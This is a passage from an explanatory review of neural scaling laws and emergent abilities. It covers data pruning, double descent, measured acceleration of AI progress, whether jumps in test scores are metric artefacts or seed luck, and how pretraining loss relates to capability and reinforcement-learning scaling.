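Choosing training examples instead of sampling them at random can make a scaling curve steeper. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argue that error falls slowly under a power law because most examples in a large random sample are redundant. They first studied this in a perceptron, a very simple network that sorts inputs into two classes with a flat boundary. With random examples, its error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so halving the error takes twice as much data.

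Examples close to the boundary are harder to classify and give the network more information about where the boundary lies. If a researcher keeps a fixed fraction of the hardest examples, the error falls exponentially at first, then returns to the old power law. But if the fraction shrinks as the pool of examples grows, the error keeps falling at least exponentially, so each halving of the error takes at most a fixed number of extra examples.

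This works only if the researcher can identify the hard examples. Sorscher and colleagues scored them with a second perceptron whose boundary might be tilted away from the true one. With a tilt of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further benefit. With a tilt of 20 degrees, that limit rises to 46%. With such a tilt, the error falls exponentially at first and then follows a power law. This change is a clear break, and the scale at which it occurs depends on the quality of the scores.

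They found the same effect in image classifiers. On photographs of house numbers, a power law limited the error when the scoring network had trained for 4 passes over the data, but not when it had trained for 40. The classifiers also beat the power law on two other image collections, including ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

Researchers dispute how far this extends. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selecting examples by score generally fails when researchers keep about 30% of the data or less, and so can't beat the power law. Sorscher and colleagues themselves found that most scoring methods worked poorly on ImageNet, where the best let them discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Both papers are about classifiers, so they don't show that data selection has broken a scaling law for pretraining loss.

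The result also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Sorscher and colleagues plot error against the number of examples they kept. The original pool grows faster than that number, so the improvement would probably look much smaller if they plotted error against the pool's size.

### Double descent

The peak between the two falls of double descent comes near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. On a graph, the curve looks like a dramatic example of larger models behaving differently from smaller ones.

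Ordinary linear regression shows why the peak occurs. Suppose a researcher uses n examples to estimate one coefficient for each of m features. When n is much larger than m, random errors in the data mostly average out. As m approaches n, the fit follows every example closely, including its errors. Some combinations of features hardly vary within the sample, so a small error in the data can produce a very large coefficient.

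Once the number of features m exceeds the number of data points n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the usual method picks the set with the smallest coefficients. With more features, it can fit the same errors in the data using smaller coefficients, which distort predictions on new data less.

For independent, normally distributed features of equal variance, a standard result gives the average squared error that noise adds to the predictions. If the noise in the data has variance 1, this error is

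- m/(n − m − 1) when m is less than n − 1
- n/(m − n − 1) when m is greater than n + 1

With 100 examples, noise adds about 1 at 50 features, 10 at 90 features and 98 at 98 features. Past the peak, it adds 11 at 110 features, 1 at 200 and 0.1 at 1,000.

Krakauer and colleagues reject double descent as evidence of emergence because they attribute it to how the fit penalises or measures complexity on either side of the threshold, and to how well the training sample represents the variation in the data.

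A later result supports them. In *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026) studied a network whose random first layer is fixed, so only the final linear layer learns. They trained it on a mixture of two sources that share the same underlying rule but have inputs on very different scales, as two hospitals' data might if they used different units. The error peaked when the network's width matched the number of examples from the large-scale source, and again when it matched the total number of examples. With more sources, and more input dimensions than examples, the error curve can have as many peaks as there are sources.

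These peaks occurred with noiseless data and a linear network. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections, showed the same pattern. Training never alters the first layer, so a wider network cannot have passed a peak by learning new features. This makes the result a very clear example of a curve that bends repeatedly without reorganisation.

A peak in the loss is not by itself evidence of emergence, though a deep network might still reorganise near its peak, as Guth and Ménard's result suggests. Double descent is unlikely to explain bends in ordinary pretraining, because a model that sees each token once usually stays far from fitting its training text exactly.

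### Faster progress by date

Two widely cited measures suggest that AI progress sped up around 2024. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. A statistical model jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, so AI models can be compared on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scores about 126 on this index and GPT-5 about 150. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024, at about 15 points a year compared with about 8 before.

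METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes skilled people. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against human time and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that this length doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025. The table in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

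At a doubling time of 207 days, task length grows 3.4-fold in a year, and at 89 days it grows 17-fold. But METR changed its set of tasks between the two publications, so comparing figures within the newer table is better. That table gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019. This average includes the fast recent years, so the earlier pace must have been slower. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which reduced some recent models' task lengths by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably a little too short.

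During this period, developers put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an algorithm makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. They used it to train reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. This change in training is a plausible cause of the acceleration, but the evidence is mostly timing, and Epoch's estimated date for the acceleration is five months before that release. Nobody has isolated the cause in the way that Porian and colleagues did for the exponent of model size.

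A bend in a graph of loss against dates doesn't mean that a scaling law has broken. If compute grows by a factor g each year and the excess loss falls as C^(−α), then the excess loss is multiplied by g^(−α) each year. With α = 0.18, a fourfold yearly increase in compute reduces the excess loss by 22% a year. If developers start to increase compute tenfold each year, the reduction becomes 34% a year. That spending decision makes the line steeper on a graph against dates but doesn't change its slope against compute.

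Reinforcement learning and long working also use compute that a pretraining law leaves out. They can raise test scores without changing how pretraining loss falls with scale, and neither the index nor the task length measures that loss. To find out whether the law broke in 2024, a researcher would have to hold the training recipe fixed and plot pretraining loss against pretraining compute. The law held in a public test of that kind, the registered forecast for the largest Delphi model.

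## Sudden jumps in test scores

Most claims that language models have emergent abilities rest on test scores, which can jump suddenly while pretraining loss continues to follow its power law. A jump may mean that the larger model is different in kind, but it could also come from how the test is scored or from chance variation in a single training run.

### The original evidence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these jumps from earlier work. They argued that nobody could have predicted the jumps by extrapolating from smaller models, because the scores stay near chance up to some scale. Most of the scores come from *few-shot prompting*, in which the model sees a few solved examples before the question but receives no further training.

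Arithmetic is the best-known case. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3 and tested it on questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?" The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Wei and colleagues report that scores began to rise with the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.4% of three-digit additions right, according to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

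Quanta Magazine (2023) reported that such leaps occurred on only about 5% of the tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of these tasks by hand and found no clear pattern in which kinds of task showed them. Some of the earliest examples came from arithmetic, but a relatively low share of the arithmetic tasks in BIG-Bench showed a leap.

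Some of the suddenness comes from the gaps between models. The GPT-3 family had no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 14-fold gap in compute. DeepMind's Gopher family had none between 7.1 billion and 280 billion, a 43-fold gap. A score that rose gradually across such a wide gap would look like a jump on the graph.

The scale at which scores jump also depends on how a model is trained. On the arithmetic benchmark, Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters to do what GPT-3 did with 13 billion. A 62-billion-parameter model from PaLM, a later Google family, beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it had used less compute than either. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested three still smaller models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on simple addition, and they scored between 98.5% and 100%. Wei and colleagues had expected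 such changes, and wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed.

### How a smooth loss can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule creates many of the leaps. Suppose that the answer to a question is ten tokens long, and the test gives a mark only if all ten are right. If a model's loss on each answer token is ℓ, it gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting all ten right is

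(e^(−ℓ))^10 = e^(−10ℓ)

The table follows a family of models in which each model has half the loss of the one before.

| Loss per answer token (nats) | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 2% | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

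The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from each model to the next. If each model is also larger than the last by the same factor, the loss follows a perfect power law. (The irreducible loss is zero here because a sum has only one right answer.) But a plot of the third column alone would show two models that can't do the task, followed by three that do it increasingly well.

A small test makes the jump look sharper. On 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly get none right, and the second would have a 16% chance of scoring zero. A researcher would need about 30,000 questions to expect ten right answers from the first model.

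Multiple-choice tests distort the curve in a different way. They usually give a mark if the model puts more probability on the right option than on any other. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 0.48 to 0.52 goes from no mark to a full mark. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this marking rule with the *Brier score*, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option. Here the Brier score would fall only from 0.27 to 0.23.

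### Testing the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3, using the four sizes that were then open to the public. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the researchers scored the answers by exact match, the longer answers showed the familiar leap. They then scored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement was smooth. They also wrote many more test questions, which revealed that even the smallest model did better than chance. (Four sizes are not many, though, and a 26-fold gap separates the two largest, so a leap could hide between the points of the smooth curve as well.)

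Next they looked at published BIG-Bench results. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed any sign of a leap. Exact match and multiple-choice marking accounted for more than 92% of the leaps that Wei had labelled by hand. It would help to know how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, since a very common metric would account for many of the leaps whatever their cause. The remaining 8% appeared under other metrics, and are sometimes mistaken for abilities that stay sudden under a continuous metric.

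LaMDA allowed a more direct comparison, because its outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice marks leapt, its Brier scores did not.

Finally, the researchers deliberately created sudden jumps in the scores of networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. One family of networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error fell below a cutoff they had chosen, the count jumped. They got a similar effect by giving a network credit only when it classified every image in a set correctly.

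These experiments show that a scoring rule can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump, and that this probably happened in several famous cases. Some jumps would also appear by chance, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations.

The objection matters for the question of breaks because it means the leap can occur without any change in the scaling law. Schaeffer and colleagues contrast this account with one by Caballero and colleagues, who attribute leaps to breaks in the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that both could be right, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to.

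### What the objection leaves open

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more cautious, saying that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages but that nothing in it rules out emergent abilities in language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

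The weakest part of the objection is its assumption that loss on the answer tokens falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues give scaling laws as a reason to expect this, but those laws describe average loss, which may not show a sudden drop in the loss on sums. Researchers therefore have to measure the loss on the task itself.

Wei and colleagues had measured LaMDA's loss on the right answers for six BIG-Bench tasks. In all six, the loss was already falling while the scores were still near chance, which supports the objection. But on the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the scale where the score began to rise sharply, and a scoring rule can't explain an elbow in the loss.

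On the other three tasks, which were multiple-choice, the loss fell early because the models gave more probability to the right options, but they also gave more to the wrong ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models making less extreme predictions. The probabilities of right and wrong options separated only at a larger scale, at about the point where the scores rose. So a falling loss on the right answer doesn't always mean that a model is getting better at choosing it.

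Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained on all three writing tasks they examined. This is weaker evidence, because some of those metrics are far from smooth. BLEU, for instance, compares runs of up to four words in the model's answer with a reference answer, and combines the results in a way that can give a perfect three-word answer a score of zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that BLEU falls steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used the Brier score and still found thresholds, although it plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

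Smooth metrics can reward something other than the ability being tested. Three in five sums of two three-digit numbers have a four-digit answer, and every one of those answers begins with 1. A model that has learned only this pattern will get that digit right without adding. Edit distance also treats 1063 and 9053 as equally good attempts at 1053, although the first is wrong by 10 and the second by 8,000. Exact match is arguably the better test of whether a model can add.

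The formula e^(−10ℓ) also assumes that every question is equally hard for a model. A model with a loss of 0.4 nats on every token of every sum will get 2% of the sums right. Another model, with a loss near zero on half of the sums and 0.8 on the rest, has the same average loss but will get 50% right. If a larger model differed from a smaller one in this way, the score would jump with no change in the average loss on sums, let alone in pretraining loss.

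GPT-3's results suggest that longer sums not only have more digits to get right but also make each digit harder. If each digit had the same chance of being right whatever the length of the sum, a score of 80.4% on three-digit addition would imply a score of about 70% or more on four-digit addition. The actual score was 25.5%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a constant, independent error rate is an approximation, but the gap here is large. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that most of the consumer models it tested still made errors on 20-digit addition.

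### Repeating the same training run

Almost all of this evidence comes from one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when researchers repeat the run many times and change only the random seed.

They trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, they labelled the position of each digit and had the models write the answer backwards, starting with the units, so that each carry was available when the model wrote the next digit. They varied the number of layers from 1 to 12 and, separately, the number of attention heads in each layer, which sets the network's width. They trained 200 models at each size.

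At many sizes the models fell into two clusters. Some got most of the 40-digit sums right, while others of the same size, trained on the same data, got almost none. If a researcher trained only one model at each size, the curve could therefore rise steadily or jump, depending on which cluster each model was in. Zhao and colleagues found examples of both in their results.

The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average over all the runs and the share of runs that scored above 20% rose more gradually. The successful runs also got better with size. The jump in the most common score resulted from a slow improvement in the odds of success.

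The measurement objection applies here too. Exact match on a 40-digit sum marks the whole answer wrong if one digit is wrong. A model with a loss of 0.1 nats per digit would get about 2% of the sums right, and one with a loss of 0.001 would get about 96%. A single broad spread of losses could therefore look like two clusters of scores. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test. They used the highest loss because an average over all the digits would have hidden rare mistakes. This measure has no threshold, and it still showed two clusters.

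No cluster of highly successful runs existed below three layers, or with only one head per layer, but one appeared suddenly at three layers or two heads. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. It is smaller than the size at which the most common score jumped, so the networks could learn general addition at sizes where most of them did not. Even at the largest sizes, some runs still failed.

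The experiment locates this minimum only approximately. If the true chance of success at some size were 1%, all 200 runs would still fail 13% of the time. Layers also come in whole numbers, so a change between two and three may look abrupt only because there is no size in between. The firmer finding is that successful runs formed a separate, high-scoring group instead of their scores gradually rising above those of the failures.

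In a second task, Zhao and colleagues trained models to count upwards from one number to another and tested them on longer sequences. As the networks got wider, the average score first fell and then rose. The successful runs improved throughout, but over part of the range of widths fewer runs succeeded. An average score can therefore fall even when the wider models that learn the task do it better than the narrower ones.

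### Language models and grammar

Training hundreds of large language models would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then resumed training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds. (The main text gives this number for both models, but an appendix says some of the larger model's results come from 20 seeds per mixture.) They tested the models on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions with four options each.

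When 5% of the training data came from MMLU, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. When MMLU's share was above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. The larger model had no cluster near zero at the 10% mixture. Increasing MMLU's share and adding parameters therefore had similar effects on the odds of success.

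The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the test questions, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the results had a single peak (p < 0.001). At the 5% mixture, clusters were visible in the loss but not in the scores, because models that all scored near zero had distinctly different losses. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the measurement objection were right.

The difference between these clusters is fairly trivial, though. Guessing gives 25% on a test with four options, so a model near zero isn't producing valid answers. The runs in the upper cluster had learned to respond in the required format, and only some had also recovered knowledge. The jumps that Wei and colleagues reported on MMLU started from about 25%, so the Qwen experiment doesn't reproduce them.

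The grammar experiment is more relevant to the question of reorganisation. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on artificial English sentences, some of which the models had to turn into questions. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could do so by moving either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules fit every question in the training data, but only the second gives correct English for a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move".

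With three layers, the models scored around 70% on these harder sentences, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, and the difference was again visible in the loss. A short description, either "it moves the main auxiliary" or "it moves the first auxiliary", predicts what nearly every six-layer model will do with a new sentence, but no such description fits the three-layer models. This change is close to what complexity scientists mean by emergence, although it is still evidence about behaviour.

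### How steady odds make the typical run jump

Suppose that a run scores 90% if it learns a task and 5% if it doesn't, and that whether it learns the task depends on the seed. Each time model size doubles, the chance of learning the task rises by the same amount, from 20% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest.

| Relative size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
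| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 32% | 32% | 5% |
| 4 | 44% | 42% | 5% |
| 8 | 56% | 53% | 90% |
| 16 | 68% | 63% | 90% |
| 32 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average score rises by about 10 points with each doubling. The most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between the third size and the fourth, even though the odds don't change unusually there.

If a researcher trained only one model at each size, they would see a clean leap, with failures up to some size and successes after it, about 31% of the time. The leap could come between any two neighbouring sizes, so two researchers might disagree about where the ability "emerges". About two-thirds of the time, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded, and the researcher would probably dismiss the result as noise.

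In a curve with one run per model size, a success proves that a model of that size can learn the task with that training recipe, so the minimum capacity is no larger than that. A failure is much weaker evidence, since even at the smallest size in the table a fifth of the runs succeed. At that size, a single run has an 80% chance of failing, and ten runs have an 11% chance of all failing. A flat stretch at the start of a published curve is therefore poor evidence that small models cannot learn the ability.

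Training several models of each size with different random seeds would also help to separate the two explanations of a jump. If the scoring rule were the only cause, the models' losses on the task should form a single cluster at each size that moves smoothly as size increases. If individual runs either learn the ability or don't, the losses should split into two clusters at sizes near the jump. Both causes could contribute to a jump on the same task.

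### How far the seed results extend

The models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch are tiny compared with commercial ones, and their tasks were chosen because they tend to produce varied results. The Qwen models are larger but still more than 100 times smaller than the largest GPT-3. They also weren't trained independently, since all the copies kept the same trained lower layers. The experiment therefore measured how much results vary by chance when a network relearns only its last part, and they may vary more or less when the whole network is trained.

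Baherwani and colleagues avoided that weakness by training ten separate versions of each of five Pythia models, the largest with 410 million parameters. They found that abilities also appeared at random times during training, when certain attention patterns formed. This suggests another interpretation of the clusters, which is that some of the failed runs would have succeeded with more training.

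Nobody has repeated the training of a frontier model hundreds of times, so it is unclear how much luck affects the abilities that first appear at that scale. The Qwen results give some reason to expect that a larger model will reliably learn what a smaller one learns only sometimes. But a larger model may be just as unreliable at learning tasks near the limit of its own capacity.

### Why a jump in score is not a break in the loss law

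A test score may jump while pretraining loss barely changes. In the earlier example of a skill that matters for 0.1% of tokens, a run that learned the skill would have a loss only 0.0025 nats lower than that of a run that didn't. This difference is half the average error of the best forecasts for the Delphi models at 10^21 FLOP. If the chance of learning the skill rose from 20% to 80% over a 32-fold increase in size, as in the table above, the expected loss would fall by an extra 0.0015 nats over that range.

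Zhao and colleagues' results fit this. Across 80 seeds, their language models' training losses formed a single smooth peak, while their losses on MMLU questions formed clusters. In the grammar experiment, the two rules gave the same answer to every training question, so even a perfect measurement of the loss on those questions could not have distinguished the models that had learned English grammar from those that had not.

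A jump in a test score is therefore no evidence that the scaling law has broken, and the jump is no more likely to be an illusion if the law holds. A harder problem for the strict reading, on which reorganisation always breaks the law, is that reorganisation may depend on the random seed. If the successful runs do have a different internal organisation, two models can sit at the same point on the same scaling curve when only one of them has reorganised. Test scores alone can't confirm that the runs differ internally.

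## Whether models with equal loss have equal capabilities

A small model trained on more text can reach the same pretraining loss as a larger one. If all models with the same loss had the same abilities, a scaling law for loss would also help predict capability, and any real change in ability would come with a change in loss. But abilities could change without a break in the law if models with equal loss can differ. Researchers have tested this by plotting test scores against loss rather than model size.

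### Scores on a single curve

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and the same basic architecture. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions, six in each language, on subjects from trivia to school mathematics.

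On each test, models of different sizes fell on roughly the same curve of score against loss. A small model that had trained for a long time scored about as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss sooner. The curve also fitted 28 of the smaller models when the researchers plotted only finished runs, so using half-trained models didn't cause the pattern. Published results for Meta's LLaMA models mostly followed a single curve too, although the largest model scored below it early in training.

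On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, which are sets of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems, in English and in Chinese translation.

To check whether the scoring rule had created the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the two exam sets with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but only because the models became less confident in wrong answers. Until they reached the threshold, they did no better than 0.75, which is the score of a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75).

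The four thresholds are strikingly close together, but the tests form two pairs of similar ones. Only three training runs reached a loss below 2.2, and the 28 smaller models all stayed near chance on these tests. The 2.2 figure has no general meaning, since loss depends on the text and how the developer splits it into tokens.

The bend that Du and colleagues found is in the relationship between loss and score, so it doesn't require a break in the scaling law. Suppose that the irreducible loss is 1.8 nats, that excess loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.18, and that the score on a four-option test rises by one percentage point for every 0.01 nats that the loss falls below 2.2. These invented numbers give the following results.

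| Relative compute | Excess loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.26 | 2.06 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 1.97 | 48% |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the excess loss by the same 34%, yet the ability seems to emerge after the second row.

### Holding the training data fixed

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for changes that would move a model off such a curve. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and varied the training data, the architecture and other features. They measured capability by the loss on the right answer to each test question, which is useful even for models too weak to score above chance.

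They found that the loss on a test, L_test, was related to the loss on ordinary text, L_text, by

L_test = E_test + K·(L_text − E_text)^κ

where each E is the irreducible loss for that text, and K and κ are constants. If the excess loss on ordinary text falls with compute as C^(−α), the excess loss on the test falls as C^(−ακ), which is also a power law. The formula also implies that if α changed at some scale, the exponent for every test would change at the same scale.

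The training data had by far the largest effect on the curve's position. The next table compares two architectures, Llama and Mamba, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba processes text in order and keeps a compressed summary of it. The Pile and C4 are general text collections, and FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages.

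| Training data | Architecture | Loss on similar text | Average loss on five tests | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

When trained on the same data, the two architectures had the same loss on similar text and nearly the same average loss on the tests. Changing the training data shifted the average test loss by up to 0.9 nats. Changing the tokenizer, model size, context length or optimiser settings had little effect.

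The match is only approximate, though. Among the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, was 0.46 nats lower than Llama's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention two possible exceptions. Some published models that share one embedding matrix between input and output did not fit the curve, and earlier work found that gradually deepening a network during training changes how its loss translates into accuracy.

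Lourie and colleagues call this pattern the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). They assume it holds in *Small-Scale Experiments*, where they change the model but not the data. Some changes to the data may also leave the curve where it is. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tried several ways of expanding a training set and found that all their benchmark results fell on one curve when plotted against validation loss, the loss on text held out from training. But larger differences in data do matter. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that open models with the same loss on a test's validation text can get different scores.

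### Models that differ at the same loss

Earlier experiments seem to contradict all this. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained networks to fill in a missing token in artificial text. Because they had generated the text from known rules, they could calculate its irreducible loss exactly and train the networks almost down to it.

Among networks with nearly equal loss, larger ones did better on new tasks than smaller ones, and performance kept improving with further training after the loss had stopped falling. The researchers also trained one network with an extra objective meant to harm its performance on new tasks without raising its loss. The table compares this network with an ordinary one of the same size, and with a hypothetical one that stores the true probabilities in a lookup table.

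| Network | Pretraining loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best possible loss and the worst results.

Liu and colleagues explain the differences by *flatness*, which measures how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Many parameter settings give the same minimal loss. Random noise in training moves a network among them, and Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the network drifts towards flatter ones. In their experiments, flatter networks did better on the new tasks. They also prove, for a toy language of matched brackets, that the flattest solution works by counting brackets, while less flat solutions in effect memorise the training sentences. Both kinds predict the missing bracket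 perfectly, but the counting solution has a much shorter description. So a network could, in principle, reorganise without any change in loss.

Du and colleagues reconcile this with the single curves by pointing out that Liu and colleagues worked almost at the loss floor, which large language models are nowhere near. The ordinary network in the table is only 0.008 nats above the floor, whereas Chinchilla is about 0.16 nats above it on the refitted formula. Far from the floor, a lower loss still reflects further learning, but a model at the floor can learn more without its loss falling.

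The two groups also tested their models differently. Du and colleagues prompted their models and scored the answers. Liu and colleagues either trained the networks further on each task (*fine-tuning*) or trained a simple classifier on their internal activity. Two models that give the same probabilities to every possible continuation will answer every prompt the same way, so prompting can't reveal a difference between them. But their internal activity can still differ, and one may learn new tasks better than the other.

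The second explanation also applies to models trained on ordinary text. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in weight decay. The standard setting of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, 2.609 nats. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but both versions did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Pretraining loss is therefore a better guide to what a model can do immediately than to what it can easily learn.

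### How regular the relationship is

A single curve is useful for forecasting only if it has a simple shape. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They asked whether performance was roughly a straight line against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth and predictable way. They sorted the others into five irregular types:

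- *Inverse*: performance gets worse as loss falls.
- *Nonmonotonic*: performance changes direction at least once.
- *Noisy*: performance improves, but the points are widely scattered.
- *Trendless*: performance has no clear relationship with loss.
- *Breakthrough*: performance is flat at first, then rises sharply.

The 39% figure doesn't refute the correspondence between loss and capability. A task would count as irregular even if models of different sizes all lay on one curve that was flat and then steep, as they did on Du and colleagues' exam questions. A noisy or trendless task is a bigger problem for the correspondence, unless the test is too small or too hard to measure improvement.

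Changing the validation text can even reverse a comparison. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on the text collection C4 and others on RedPajama. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted these models' scores on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, against loss on C4, and the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner as loss fell. When they plotted the same scores against loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner. RedPajama contains a lot of code, which probably gave its models a low loss on code without making them better at CoQA.

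Details of the test matter too. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and the groups' results showed different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one group's results but improved steadily in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results seemed to show no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

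Part of the difficulty is that models with the same average loss can make different errors. Hu and colleagues compared three versions of their neural forecaster on ten benchmarks. All three used a model's past scores, but one also used its average loss and another also used its probabilities for individual tokens. Adding the average loss made the forecasts worse on eight of the ten, while the version with token probabilities was the best on all ten. The probabilities therefore contain information about capability that the average leaves out.

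### Capability after reinforcement learning

Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which further weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability. Reinforcement learning rewards successful answers instead of accurate predictions of ordinary text, so test scores can rise a lot after pretraining ends.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a law for this second stage. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate R on 1,000 problems they had held out. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted more reliably than a power law:

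R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^g)

Here C is the compute used in reinforcement learning, R_0 is the starting pass rate, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and g sets how steep the curve is. If g = 1, the model has made 91% of the gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times.

A steep stretch in the middle of this curve is normal, so it isn't evidence of a break. Well beyond C_mid, the remaining gap R_max − R is close to (R_max − R_0)·(C_mid/C)^g, which is a power law. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time and closely predicted the next 50,000.

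The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Both versions started from the same model, so pretraining loss could not have predicted the difference. Pretraining still matters, since a larger model had a higher ceiling.

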